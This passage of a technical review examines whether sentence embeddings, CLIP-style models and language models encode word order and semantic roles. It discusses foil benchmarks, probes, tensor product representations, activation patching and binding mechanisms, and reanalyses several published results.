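| A hound sank its teeth into a guy | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A trained embedding model does far better on the last row, because it has learned that "hound" is close to "dog". But only the change of order lowers the reversal's similarity below 1, while every imperfect word replacement lowers the paraphrase's. The paraphrase scores higher only if changing the order moves the vector further than changing the wording does. This can't happen in an embedding that ignores word order, because the reversal then has a similarity of 1, the highest possible score.

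Image captions provide many natural examples of reversals. One set of three captions in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024) starts from "A street light in front of a colorful train on a bridge". The wrong caption, "A colorful train in front of a street light on a bridge", contains exactly the same words. The correct paraphrase adds "is", "with" and "it", which lowers its word overlap with the original to 0.77.

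Rizwan and colleagues used 4,752 such triples to test language models and embedding models. A model succeeded on a triple only if the original and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the wrong caption. A model that ranked the three distances at random would succeed a third of the time. A model that ignored word order would never succeed when the wrong caption only rearranged the original's words, because the distance between those two captions would be zero.

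The embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM, were nearly perfect on a different set of triples in which the wrong sentence names another person or place. On the captions, they did best when the main object changed and poorly when only a property or a relation changed. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that these models learn in training to use the easiest signal available. That seems plausible, since a model trained to distinguish a matching text from mostly unrelated ones can usually do so from the vocabulary.

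### Sentence Smith

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tests which changes of meaning embedding models miss. It creates foils, which are altered sentences that contradict the original, by editing meaning instead of words. A parser turns a sentence into a graph whose links show who did what to whom. A rule changes one thing in the graph, and a generator turns the result back into English. The program keeps a foil only if an inference model classifies it as contradicting the original with more than 90% confidence.

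Each test item has an original sentence, a true paraphrase and a foil. The embedding model is right if it places the original closer to the paraphrase than to the foil. Two people checked 200 of the foils and agreed that nearly all changed the meaning, although roughly two in five read less fluently than the original.

Li and colleagues tested 29 embedding models on two sets. One used paraphrases from PAWS, which had an average overlap of 0.90 with the originals, and the other used paraphrases written by ChatGPT, with an overlap of 0.40. The models averaged 92% accuracy on the PAWS set and 58% on the ChatGPT set. The foils came from the same procedure in both sets, so much of this difference came from the wording of the true paraphrases. LaBSE had the best score on the PAWS set, 97%, but got 55% on the ChatGPT set. The best score on the ChatGPT set was 82%, from sentence-t5-large.

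The table shows the five kinds of foil, with examples based on "The big snake bites the tiger". The shares of foils are for the ChatGPT set.

| Change | Example | Share of foils | Share of errors | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles swapped | The tiger bites the big snake | 15.3% | 20.8% | 57% |
| Detail removed | The big snake bites | 9.6% | 10.3% | 45% |
| More general word | The big animal bites the tiger | 8.2% | 8.7% | 44% |
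| Antonym | The small snake bites the tiger | 30.4% | 31.0% | 42% |
| Negation | The big snake doesn't bite the tiger | 36.5% | 29.2% | 33% |

The five figures in the fourth column appear to be shares of all errors, because they add up to 100% and the text of Li and colleagues' paper describes the 9% for more general words as a share of all confusions. The paper presents the column as the percentage of cases in which each kind of foil fools a model, which would make role swaps easier than negation. But the test contained more than twice as many negations as role swaps. The last column adjusts for this difference, using the models' average error rate of 42% on the ChatGPT set. On this reading, role swaps were the hardest foils and negation the easiest. They remain so when both sets are pooled, with error rates of about 50% for role swaps and 30% for negation.

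However, more than half of the role swaps must also have changed some words. One of the 29 models, Komninos, just averages word vectors, so it cannot get a foil right if the foil has exactly the same words as the original. Yet it was wrong on only 8.6% of the PAWS set, where 18.5% of the foils were role swaps. In one printed example, the program turned "Jean-Marc Wenger, who lives in Klingau" into a Wenger resident named Jean-Marc Klonau, misspelling the town as it swapped the names. If the swaps had kept the same words, the models would probably have done worse.

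### Comparing across languages

*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping group of researchers, removed the advantage a foil gets from sharing words with the original sentence. It compared the English sentence and its foil with a translation of the sentence. For the German "Der Hund biss den Mann", a model would have to score "The dog bit the man" as more similar than "The man bit the dog". Neither shares any words with the German, so a model that ignores word order would give both the same score.

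Negation was again the easiest change on average. On role swaps, LaBSE was right 83% to 91% of the time across three collections of texts, where guessing gives 50%. Qwen3-Embedding-8B was right 71% to 82% of the time, and the smallest model in its family 63% to 73%. Size helped within that family, but LaBSE did better than the 8B model despite being much smaller. LaBSE was trained on translated sentence pairs that included difficult wrong answers, which is close to what this test requires.

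These are averages over as many as 275 languages, including many that the models handle poorly, so they understate what the models can do in German or Spanish. However, a model could easily reject some foils without identifying any roles. In one original sentence, a team is looking for an effect caused by tidal forces. In its foil, "the tide looks at" effects and the team forces dark matter to darken. Michail and colleagues count such foils as valid because the meaning has changed.

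Extra training can make a model very good at telling one kind of foil from a paraphrase. Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?*, tested statements such as "An online gaming account is a subclass of an online account". A language model wrote the foils, with instructions to keep the vocabulary similar and make the relation false. The best existing model gave the paraphrase a higher similarity score than the foil 73.9% of the time, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large did so 38.8% of the time. After training on such foils, an older model, MPNet, rose from 63.6% to 98.5%, but it often became worse at the practical task of finding which classes belong under which. Babaei Giglou and colleagues conclude that it had probably learned to recognise the pattern of the foils. Many of the foils also replace one class with another instead of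 reversing the relation, so the scores are only indirect evidence about argument swaps.

### Four cells instead of two

Apart from the translation test, these experiments compare a foil that reuses most of the original's words with a paraphrase that uses more new ones. A low score can therefore mean that a model doesn't represent the change in meaning, or that it does but gives more weight to the wording. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) separates these explanations by varying meaning and wording independently. It pairs each of 20 original sentences with two sentences in similar words and two in mostly different words. In each set of two, one sentence has the same meaning as the original and the other has the opposite meaning. Half of the 80 pairs are for judging whether two hypotheses are distinct, and half are for judging whether a rewrite preserves an instruction.

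Frias used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well similarity scores separate the two meanings. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen same-meaning pair scores higher than a randomly chosen opposite-meaning pair. Suppose two same-meaning pairs score 0.90 and 0.60, and two opposite-meaning pairs score 0.80 and 0.50. The same-meaning pair scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons (0.90 against 0.80, 0.90 against 0.50, and 0.60 against 0.50), so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 means the scores separate the meanings no better than chance, and a value of 0 means every opposite-meaning pair scored higher than every same-meaning pair.

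An AUROC of 0 looks like a model that has learned the distinction backwards. But an embedding can also get 0 while registering every reversal correctly, as these invented similarities show:

| | Similar words | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Opposite meaning | 0.90 | 0.55 |

Within each column, the same-meaning pair scores higher, so the AUROC is 1. If a test contains only reversals that use similar words and paraphrases that use different words, the reversals score 0.90 and the paraphrases score 0.60, so the AUROC is 0.

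People tend to write test sets of this kind because negating a sentence takes only a word or two, while paraphrasing it replaces most of the words. In Frias's material, natural reversals had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full rewrites about 0.06. Frias first compared only those two cells, testing nine configurations of seven embedding models on both tasks. The AUROC was exactly 0.000 in 13 of the 18 comparisons and never above 0.040. When Frias used all four cells and compared meanings only at similar levels of overlap, the AUROCs for the same configurations were between 0.440 and 0.815.

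The distances between the vectors changed in the same way. Without matching, a reversal moved the vector less than a rewrite in all 180 cases, but with matching it moved the vector further in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two best models also separated reversals from paraphrases with the same overlap (about 0.72) fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90.

Wording still had by far the larger effect. The same scores separated pairs with high word overlap from pairs with low overlap with an AUROC of at least 0.975 in every configuration, though Frias had deliberately set the two levels far apart. A program that treats every pair above a fixed similarity as equivalent therefore has trouble even with a good model. The best cut-off differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs in similar words and pairs in different words, and the program has no information about which kind of pair it is scoring.

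The scores of individual configurations are very uncertain because each cell has only ten pairs per task. One person labelled all the pairs, and the sentences are short instructions in a single style. Frias also mostly reversed polarity, as in "do" and "do not", rather than who did what to whom. Argument swaps are the extreme case, with an overlap of 1, so the naive comparison is probably at least as misleading for them.

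To test argument swaps in the same way, a researcher needs paraphrases that also keep all the original words. Moving an adverb provides them. For "The dog bit the man yesterday", the four cells could be:

| | Same words | Mostly different words |
|---|---|---|
| Same roles | Yesterday the dog bit the man | A day ago a hound sank its teeth into some guy |
| Swapped roles | Yesterday the man bit the dog | A day ago some guy sank his teeth into a hound |

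An order-blind model can't tell the two sentences in either column apart, provided "its" and "his" don't give them away.

### Captions and images

Embeddings can also match texts with images. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, has one encoder for images and another for text, and training gives an image and its caption similar vectors. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested CLIP and three similar models on more than 50,000 cases. In the relation test, a model chooses between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Another test swaps properties, as in a crouched cat beside an open door and an open cat beside a crouched door.

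CLIP chose the right caption 63% of the time for relations and 62% for properties, where chance is 50%. BLIP scored 88% on properties but averaged 66% on spatial relations and 56% on verb relations. Flava scored 73% on properties and 25% on relations.

Flava's 25% is too far below chance for a model that ignores word order, and CLIP is not strictly a bag of words either. On one set, it picked the original caption from five word orders 46% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Order affected CLIP's scores, but not enough for reliable matching.

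Yuksekgonul and colleagues explain this by how the models are trained. They shuffled the words within the captions in two standard collections, and most models still matched the captions to the right images nearly as well as before. Few captions in such collections differ only in word order, so a model can do well in training without learning much about order.

To fix this, they trained CLIP further with wrong captions that swapped nouns, adjectives or other phrases, and with images that closely resembled the right one. The new model, NegCLIP, scored 81% on relations and 71% on properties. On the test with five word orders, it scored 86%, up from 46%. Part of that last gain may come from learning to reject clumsy sentences without considering the image. The gain is smaller on SugarCrepe, a later test whose wrong captions are fluent and sensible, where NegCLIP scores 75% on swapped captions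 and the original CLIP scores 62%.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, asked whether CLIP's vectors lack information about which property belongs to which object, or whether the comparison between image and text vectors fails to use it. They worked mostly with artificial scenes, such as a red cube beside a blue sphere. CLIP chose the right caption over one with the properties swapped 50% to 58% of the time. Probes trained to read a given object's property were right 95% to 99% of the time on image vectors alone and at least 99% of the time on text vectors alone, even for combinations of object and property that were not in their training data.

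A control experiment makes the probe result for text less conclusive. Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to register which properties were present but not which object had them. A probe on those encoders' text vectors still reached 85% accuracy, compared with 12% expected from guessing, so the vectors contained some information about which object had which property.

A second experiment gives better evidence. Koishigarina and colleagues left both encoders unchanged and multiplied every text vector t by a single learned matrix A before comparing it with the image vector v, so the score became v · At instead of v · t. Accuracy on one set of scenes rose from 58% to 95%. Multiplying by the matrix can't add information about a caption, so the text vectors must already have contained information about which object had which property. The image vectors contained it too, but along different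 directions, so the original comparison missed the match. The method also helped with relations in real photographs, raising CLIP's score on the horse-and-grass test from 63% to 82%.

The same problem can arise when a program compares two texts. Suppose the vector for "The dog bit the man" is c + r and the vector for its reversal is c − r, where c represents the shared content and has length 1, and r represents the roles, is perpendicular to c and has length ε. Their similarity is

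cos = (1 − ε²) / (1 + ε²).

With ε = 0.2, the similarity score is 0.92, high enough for many programs to treat the two sentences as equivalent. But a probe that measures only the direction of r can tell them apart every time.

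## Where subject and object are represented inside a model

A sentence and its reversal can have nearly identical vectors and still differ in a small component that records the roles. Researchers look for such a component in a language model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. Two studies that did this using sentences without plausibility cues seem to reach conflicting conclusions. Denning and colleagues found that roles have little influence on a model's sentence vectors, while Zhang and McCoy found that they could rebuild such vectors quite accurately from words paired with roles.

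For autoregressive models, both studies used the vector for the sentence's final full stop, because that token comes after all the words and its vector can include information from each of them.

### Swapped sentences and passive paraphrases

Denning and colleagues wrote 94 sentences like "The lawyer saved the author" and compared each one with four altered versions.

| Altered version | Main words | Construction | Roles |
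|---|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer | Synonyms | Active | Same |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Same | Passive | Same |
| The author saved the lawyer | Same | Active | Swapped |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | Synonyms | Passive | Swapped |

They tested BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In all four, the original sentence's vector had a higher cosine similarity to the vector of the swapped active sentence than to that of the passive paraphrase. People who rated the same pairs instead judged the passive paraphrase to be about as close to the original as the active sentence with synonyms, and the swapped sentence about as far away as the one in which everything had changed.

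As in many tests of text embeddings, the swapped sentence is closer to the original in wording, because the passive adds "was" and "by". Wording had a large effect on these vectors. In every model, "The author saved the lawyer" was closer to the original than "The attorney rescued the writer" was. The experiment therefore shows that roles affect the vectors less than wording and construction do, but the vectors may still contain information about roles.

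Distances between vectors can also be a poor guide to what a model does with them. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* compared the vectors for "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and in its reversal. In the late layers of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, a word's two vectors in such pairs were typically 0.19 apart (1 minus the cosine similarity), compared with 0.48 for an ambiguous word such as "bank" in its two meanings. The vectors for ambiguous words moved closer together again after the middle layers. Yet when the researchers copied an ambiguous word's late-layer vector from one sentence into the other, about 95% of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence the vector came from. This shows that a difference between vectors can shrink and still determine the output, though the researchers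 did not repeat the test with swapped roles.

### Words multiplied by roles

Zhang and McCoy tested whether sentence vectors are tensor product representations, which have the general form

Σ f_i ⊗ r_i,

with f_i the vector for a word and r_i the vector for its role. As an example, let chef = (2, 1) and actor = (1, 3), and let the role vectors be subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1). The verb "sees" contributes the same term to both sentences, so the example leaves it out.

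Each product has two columns. The first is the word vector times the first number of the role vector, and the second is the word vector times the second number. The chef as subject gives the columns (2, 1) and (2, 1), and the actor as object gives (1, 3) and (−1, −3). Adding the two products gives the first row of the table.

| Sentence | Plain sum of word vectors | Products, first column | Products, second column |
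|---|---|---|---|
| Chef sees actor | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (1, −2) |
| Actor sees chef | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (−1, 2) |

With these role vectors, the first column is the plain sum, and the second column changes sign when the arguments swap places. Adding the two columns and halving the result gives the subject, which is the chef (2, 1) in the first sentence and the actor (1, 3) in the second. Subtracting the second column from the first and halving the result gives the object.

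McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, define a bag of words as a structure in which every word has the same role. They tried to reproduce the vectors of four sentence encoders that predate transformers. For three of them, a bag of words reproduced the vectors nearly as well as any scheme with distinct roles. The sentences were ordinary image captions, whose words usually allow only one sensible arrangement, so distinct roles may have added little.

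A real network need not store the products as neatly as the example does. Zhang and McCoy therefore passed the sum through a learned linear map:

h = W vec(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b,

where vec writes the table of products as one long list. They adjusted the word vectors, the role vectors, W and b until h matched the model's own vectors as closely as possible. Every sentence followed the template "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]". With 77 occupations for each noun and five verbs, that makes 77 × 77 × 5 = 29,645 sentences, of which they kept a tenth for the final test.

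They measured the match by R², the share of the variance in the model's vectors that the formula explains.

| Model | Type | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding model | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding model | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding model | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language model | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language model | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language model | 0.64 |

A high R² does not prove that a model represents roles. Suppose the part of each vector that depends only on which words occur is five times as long as the part that depends on their roles. A plain sum of word vectors could then explain 96% of the variance and still give every sentence the same vector as its reversal.

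The probes in the same study are better evidence. Zhang and McCoy trained linear probes to predict from the sentence vector which of the 77 occupations was the subject or the object. The probes were right 96% to 100% of the time on ModernBERT, EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-8B. If the vectors did not depend on word order, a probe could identify the right subject only about half the time.

Zhang and McCoy also calculated probes from the formula, without training them, and these were right 90% to 100% of the time. The calculation uses the same vector for "chef" whether the chef is the subject or the object, so the models seem to have one code for the word, which they combine with different roles. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) reports further evidence for this. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues fitted a similar formula to sentences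 in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the formula still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject.

### A role or a place in the sentence

In Zhang and McCoy's template, the subject is always the second word and the object always the sixth, so a formula with roles called "subject" and "object" makes the same predictions as one with roles called "second word" and "sixth word". They chose a fixed structure to know in advance which information to look for, but as a result their experiments don't show whether the model encodes roles or positions.

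Denning and colleagues' second experiment required a code for roles that stays the same when the construction changes. It used 12 ways of saying that a man gave a woman some milk, including "It was the milk that the man gave the woman" and "The woman was given the milk by the man". The giver comes before the receiver in six and after in the other six. Each also had a version in which the woman was the giver.

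McCoy, Soulos and colleagues compared the two kinds of code in seven language models, from GPT-2 XL to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They first trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the vector for its full stop. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the network reproduced every sentence correctly from every layer they tried. For a more varied set that included passives and subordinate clauses, it usually reproduced more than half of the sentences word for word. The full stop's vector therefore contains much information about word order.

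McCoy, Soulos and colleagues then replaced the real vectors with sums of word–role products and checked whether the network could still write out the sentences. In the varied set, roles based on a word's position, counted from both ends of the sentence, worked much better than roles based on its grammatical relations. They conclude that the representation at the full stop mainly captures linear order. Their grammatical relations were categories such as subject and object, so they did not directly test whether the network encodes agent and patient.

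A code for word positions would explain both of the results that seemed to conflict. A probe could use it to find the subject if the subject were always the second word. The code would also place "The lawyer saved the author" closer to "The author saved the lawyer", which only swaps two words, than to the passive "The author was saved by the lawyer", which moves or adds almost every word. The words and their order would still be enough to work out who saved whom, but the lawyer would have one code as the agent of the active sentence and another as the agent of the passive.

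Denning and colleagues' similarity scores for the 12 constructions fit this account fairly well. When two constructions differed in only one grammatical feature, such as active or passive voice, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon placed sentences with the same roles closer together than sentences with opposite roles. When the constructions differed in two or three features, this pattern disappeared in Llama 2 and Persimmon and reversed in GPT-2. People rated sentences with the same roles as more similar in every case.

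### Can a linear classifier detect a change of sign?

Similarity scores could miss role information that occupies only a small part of the vector, so Denning and colleagues also trained classifiers to look for it. They subtracted one sentence's vector from another's and gave the difference d to a linear support vector machine, which classifies by the sign of w · d + b. They trained it to distinguish pairs of sentences with the same giver from pairs with opposite givers. They used ten constructions for training and the other two for testing, and repeated this for all 66 ways of choosing two test constructions from the 12.

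Accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best layer, the fifth in GPT-2, averaged about 63%, but its scores on different pairs of constructions ranged from 32% to 99.5%. Denning and colleagues took these results as limited evidence that the vectors contain role information.

How much the low scores mean depends on the order in which the vectors were subtracted, which the description of the method does not specify. This point is inferred from the design and is not a published finding. Suppose a model encodes roles by a sign, as in the chef and actor example, so that a sentence's vector contains +r if the man is the giver and −r if the woman is. Subtracting the vectors of two sentences cancels r if the giver is the same, but leaves +2r or −2r if the givers are opposite, depending on which sentence comes first. The "same" pairs then lie at zero, between two groups of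 "opposite" pairs, and a linear classifier cannot separate them from both groups with a single cut-off.

The problem doesn't depend on a sign code. Let M₁ and W₁ be the vectors for one construction with the man and the woman as the giver, and M₂ and W₂ the vectors for another. If the first construction always comes first, the four pairs are

- same giver: M₁ − M₂ and W₁ − W₂
- opposite givers: M₁ − W₂ and W₁ − M₂

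Both lines add up to M₁ + W₁ − M₂ − W₂. A linear score must therefore have the same total for the two "same" pairs as for the two "opposite" pairs, so it can't be positive for both "same" pairs and negative for both "opposite" pairs. At most three of the four answers can be right, so accuracy can't exceed 75%, however clearly the vectors encode the roles. A support vector machine would end up at about 50%, because the two classes have the same average in every group of four and training therefore can't reduce the total penalty below that of a constant score. Joining the two vectors end to end instead of subtracting them leads to the same limit.

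But some of the published scores, including the 99.5%, are above 75%. If the classifiers were linear, the sentences in each pair must have had a more helpful order. For example, Denning and colleagues may always have subtracted the version with the woman as the giver from the version with the man as the giver. Every "opposite" pair would then contain +2r, and one cut-off would be enough. In that case, the low scores suggest that the tested vectors have no strong code for the giver that a linear classifier can carry over from ten constructions to two new ones. The models could still represent the giver in another form.

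With this order of subtraction, a code for positions could also produce very uneven scores. This could happen if the classifier relied only on whether the man is mentioned before the woman and had learned from constructions in which the giver comes first.

| The two test constructions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Giver first in both | 100% |
| Giver first in one, last in the other | 25% |
| Giver last in both | 50% |

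GPT-2's results partly follow this pattern. One of its highest scores, 98.5%, came from two constructions in the same voice, and its lowest, 32%, came from an active and a passive. A score that far below 50% suggests that the classifier picked up a real signal whose meaning reversed between the constructions. Denning and colleagues suggest overfitting instead. Position can't fully explain the results, because four other combinations of an active and a passive scored between 40% and 77%.

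A probe applied to one sentence at a time would avoid the problem. It would be trained to classify whether the man or the woman is the giver, and a program would then compare its outputs for the two sentences. Such a probe can easily decode a sign code, because +r and −r lie on opposite sides of zero.

The Structural Probe tests for grammatical structure by measuring the squared distance between the vectors of two words. This distance shows whether the words are grammatically linked, but it is the same in both directions. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) point out in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* that the Structural Probe therefore can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from its reversal. Their newer Polar Probe also uses the direction of the difference between the vectors. The direction indicates the type of link, such as subject or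 object, and the sign indicates which word depends on the other. The Polar Probe separated the types of link with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.74 for the Structural Probe and 0.50 for a Polar Probe trained on a network with random weights. Part of that success probably comes from the words themselves, since the models' unprocessed vectors already reached 0.80.

### The nouns' own vectors

Information about roles may also be easier to find at the nouns than at the end of the sentence. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained a probe for each layer of BERT and GPT-2 to tell subjects from objects, using 864 nouns of each kind from annotated English text. They then separated nouns in their usual role, such as a chef who chops, from nouns in an unusual one, such as an onion that chops. They decided which role was usual for a noun by applying a probe to its vector before the network had added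 any context.

The BERT probes were accurate in every layer for nouns in their usual role, but became accurate only after the middle layers for nouns in an unusual role. BERT's early layers thus mostly reflect what kind of thing the noun refers to, and its later layers use word order to override this where necessary. Most nouns in ordinary text are in their usual role, so an average over all nouns would have hidden this difference between layers.

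In a second test, Papadimitriou and colleagues kept the words constant and used a program to swap subjects and objects in real sentences, producing examples such as "A hand raises her girl". In the higher layers, the probes usually classified the nouns correctly both before and after the swap. The researchers also tested whether approximate word position was enough to identify the roles, by scrambling sentences so that no word moved more than two places. Probes trained and tested on these sentences performed close to chance on nouns in unusual roles. This control is hard to interpret, because moving two nouns by two places each can reverse their order, and then no reader could recover the original roles.

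The GPT-2 results looked similar but support a narrower conclusion. GPT-2 computes the vector for "chef" in "The chef chopped the onion" before it reaches the verb, so the vector can't reflect whether the chef chops something or is chopped. The only useful sign at that point is that no verb has appeared yet. BERT has access to the whole sentence, so it doesn't have this limitation. But the probes compared subjects with direct objects, so even the BERT result doesn't show whether BERT represents the agents of active and passive sentences in the same way.

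Probing scores on ordinary text also reflect both word order and other cues. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained small autoregressive models on Wikipedia and tested whether the models could find the answers to questions such as "Who took a walk?" For this test, they froze the transformer layers and trained only the output layer and the token embeddings. The F1 score, which here measures the overlap between the predicted and correct answers, was 36–45%, compared with 24–26% when the frozen layers had random weights. Training the whole model raised the score to 45–66%.

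The models had clearly learned something useful for the task in pretraining, but the scores don't measure how often they used word order to identify the agent. A model can answer many questions about ordinary sentences by judging what is plausible, and F1 gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the right one.

### An attention head that follows the giver

The clearest sign of a representation that carries over to new constructions comes from BERT's attention heads. Denning and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the attention weights between the giver, the receiver, the verb and the thing given. Using the best of BERT's 144 heads (head 5 in layer 11), the classifier reached 79% accuracy on new constructions. Accuracy fell only from 80% when the training and test constructions had no differences in grammatical features to 78% when they had three.

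In this head, the verb and the word for the thing given both attended more to the giver than to the receiver. This held in most of the constructions, whether the giver came first or last. The 79% figure doesn't by itself show that attention heads represent roles better than hidden units do, because the classifiers had different tasks. The researchers had already located the relevant words for the classifier that used attention weights, while the other had to find the roles in a single vector for the whole sentence. They analysed heads only in BERT, since a word in an autoregressive model can't attend to words that come after it.

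### Changing the activations

A probe can find information that a model never uses. To test whether a model uses it, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes accordingly. Zhang and McCoy gave language models prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the next word should be "linguist". They ran a second prompt with an actor in place of the linguist and copied activations from the first run into it. At the right layer and token, this moved the second answer towards "linguist". They then calculated the necessary change from their formula instead, as

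W((f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject),

and the effects were almost identical, with correlations above 0.999 in all three models they tested.

The word–role products therefore capture something that influences the models' answers. But the prompt is a weak test of roles. It mentions the student twice, so a model can finish it correctly by naming the other person, without working out who saw whom.

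McCoy, Soulos and colleagues edited GPT-OSS-20B's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that "clever" modified the object instead of the subject. The model then behaved as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Both sentences contain the same words, so a bag-of-words representation could not be edited this way.

The same model converted active sentences into passives with 94% accuracy, including sentences with relative clauses, so it can carry roles from one construction to another when a task requires it. While the model generates the passive, its attention layers can draw on the vectors for every word of the original sentence, so the conversion doesn't require a single vector that stores the roles in a fixed form.

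## How a model finds the right fact in its context

"Alice loves Bob. Carol loves David." states the same relation twice, so a model must find the right fact to answer whom Carol loves. A model that ignores word order has three equally good answers. The four names can fill the four places in 24 ways, and in the 12 where Carol is the one who loves, she loves Alice, Bob and David in four each. To answer David, a model has to bind each name to its role and to the other name in the same fact. If it tracked only roles, it could identify Bob and David as the people loved, but not which of them Carol loves.

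### Labels that tie two words together

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model gives both members of a pair the same internal label, a binding ID. Their prompts placed Alice in the capital city of France, for example, and Bob in the capital city of Thailand. For pair number k, the activations would be

- person: f(person) + b(k)
- country: g(country) + b′(k)

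where b(k) and b′(k) are two matching forms of the label. To find where Bob lives, the model looks for the country whose label matches Bob's. The word–role products of the previous section multiply vectors, but here addition is enough because every token keeps its own vector. If the model added all four vectors together, the total would be the same whichever person went with which country.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt swapped the two countries' labels inside a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model without changing the prompt. Accuracy fell from 99–100% to 0–3%, as expected if the model now matched Alice with Thailand. Swapping the people's labels had the same effect, and swapping both sets restored accuracy to 97–99%. The researchers also changed the position encodings so that the two people's tokens seemed to trade places, which hardly affected the answers. Once the label is part of a token's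 vector, the model apparently matches the pair without using the token's position.

The labels seem to come from the order in which items are mentioned. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, used lists of boxes and their contents, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They found a direction in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters along which the boxes' vectors lined up in their order of mention. When they moved the vector for Box Z one step along this direction, the model answered that Box Z contained the stone, and after two steps it answered that the box contained the map. Some steps skipped or repeated an item, so the spacing along the direction is not perfectly even.

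Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, showed that a model can locate a word in its context before retrieving the word itself. They gave Llama 3 70B stories in which two characters fill containers with drinks. In one example, where the right answer was "coffee", they replaced the vector at the prompt's last token with the corresponding vector from another story, where the answer was "tea". When they replaced it at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which had the same position in the original story as "tea" had in the other. When they replaced it after layer 56, the model answered "tea". The vector therefore held a pointer to the drink's position in the earlier layers and the drink itself only in the later ones.

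### Zhou's order-of-mention hypothesis

If the pointer really encodes a place, it should be the same in every context. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, tested this in October 2026 with lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." Zhou recorded the vector at the last token of the prompt, once for a question about Alice and once for a question about Bob, and subtracted one from the other. The average of this difference over many lists is what Zhou calls the ordinal vector. The hypothesis is that at some intermediate layer

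h(C, q) = c(C) + a(p) + ε.

- h(C, q) is the model's state, meaning its vector at the last token, for context C and question q.
- c(C), the context offset, is everything that the questions about one context have in common.
- a(p), the fact address, depends only on p, the place of the relevant fact in the order of mention. It is the same in every context.
- ε is the error, which has to be small for the hypothesis to be useful.

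Switching from a question about the first fact to one about the second cancels c(C) and leaves a(2) − a(1), apart from the error. This difference contains no names. If Bob's fact comes first, switching from Alice to Bob gives the opposite, a(1) − a(2). A vector that stood for Bob would not change sign when the order of the facts changed.

The measurements came close to both predictions. In Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, the change for new pairs of names had an average cosine of 0.93, 0.88 and 0.92 with the ordinal vector, respectively. Swapping the order of the two facts gave cosines of −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85 between the old and new vectors.

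A model must use the name in the question to find the relevant fact. Zhou compared contexts in which the same four names appeared at every place in the list. In the first layer, the name in the question explained 93% to 99% of the variance between questions. In the layers chosen for the main tests, it explained almost none, while order of mention explained 64% in Qwen, 22% in Gemma and 44% in Llama. Gemma's figure is low partly because the answer already explained 43% there.

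Two controls tested whether the models track the order of facts, names or tokens. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In all three models, the state was closer to the address for the fact's place than to the one for the name's place on at least 96% of questions where the two places differed. Zhou also added filler text to separate a fact's place in the list from its distance in tokens. The ordinal vector mostly selected the fact at the expected place, though this preference was much weaker in Llama than in Qwen.

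This organisation appears early in training. Zhou tested saved versions of OLMo 2 7B, an open model. After 5 billion tokens of training, the change between questions hardly depended on the order of the facts. By 42 billion tokens, reversing the order of the facts also reversed this change, although the model still answered only half the questions correctly.

### Moving the model to another fact

Zhou then added the ordinal vector to prompts with four facts and new names. One list begins "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", and the question is what Petra eats. Adding the vector for a step from the first fact to the second should make the model answer "amaranth", a word that wasn't used to calculate the vector.

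| Change to the model's state | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal vector added | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Random vector of the same length added | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| State replaced with the model's own state for the intended question | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |
| Ordinal vector added, facts stated in a short paragraph | 44.5% | 42.4% | 14.0% |

The percentages show how often the model named the intended food. The last row comes from different lists, on which the vector also did slightly worse without the paragraph.

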